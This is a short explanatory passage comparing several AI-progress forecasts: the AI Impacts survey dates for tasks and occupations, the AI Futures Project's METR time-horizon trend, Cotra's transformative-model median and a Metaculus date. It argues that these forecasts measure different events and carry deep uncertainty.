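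The AI Impacts dates for machines doing every task (2047) and every occupation (2116) can hardly both be right, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. AI Impacts asked when machines could do the work, not when employers would use them, so slow adoption doesn't explain the 69-year gap. It randomly assigned researchers to one question or the other, and the wording alone seems to have changed their answers by decades. The date for tasks had also moved from 2060 to 2047 in the year since the previous survey. Answers this unstable show that researchers are very uncertain, and neither date is reliable enough to treat as a measurement.

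The AI Futures Project relies on more explicit evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by its members Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimates that METR's time horizons currently double every 4 to 4.5 months. Others can check that trend and disagree with the extrapolation. The trend describes software tasks, though, so it supports forecasts of automated AI research much better than forecasts of robot nurses or roofers.

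Cotra's median date of 2050 is for a transformative model, which is a different event again. Only the AI Impacts questions cover all physical work, and neither is about when robots will outdo people at most of it. The 2028 date from Metaculus is a forecast about conversation, exams and a video game, not superhuman robots.
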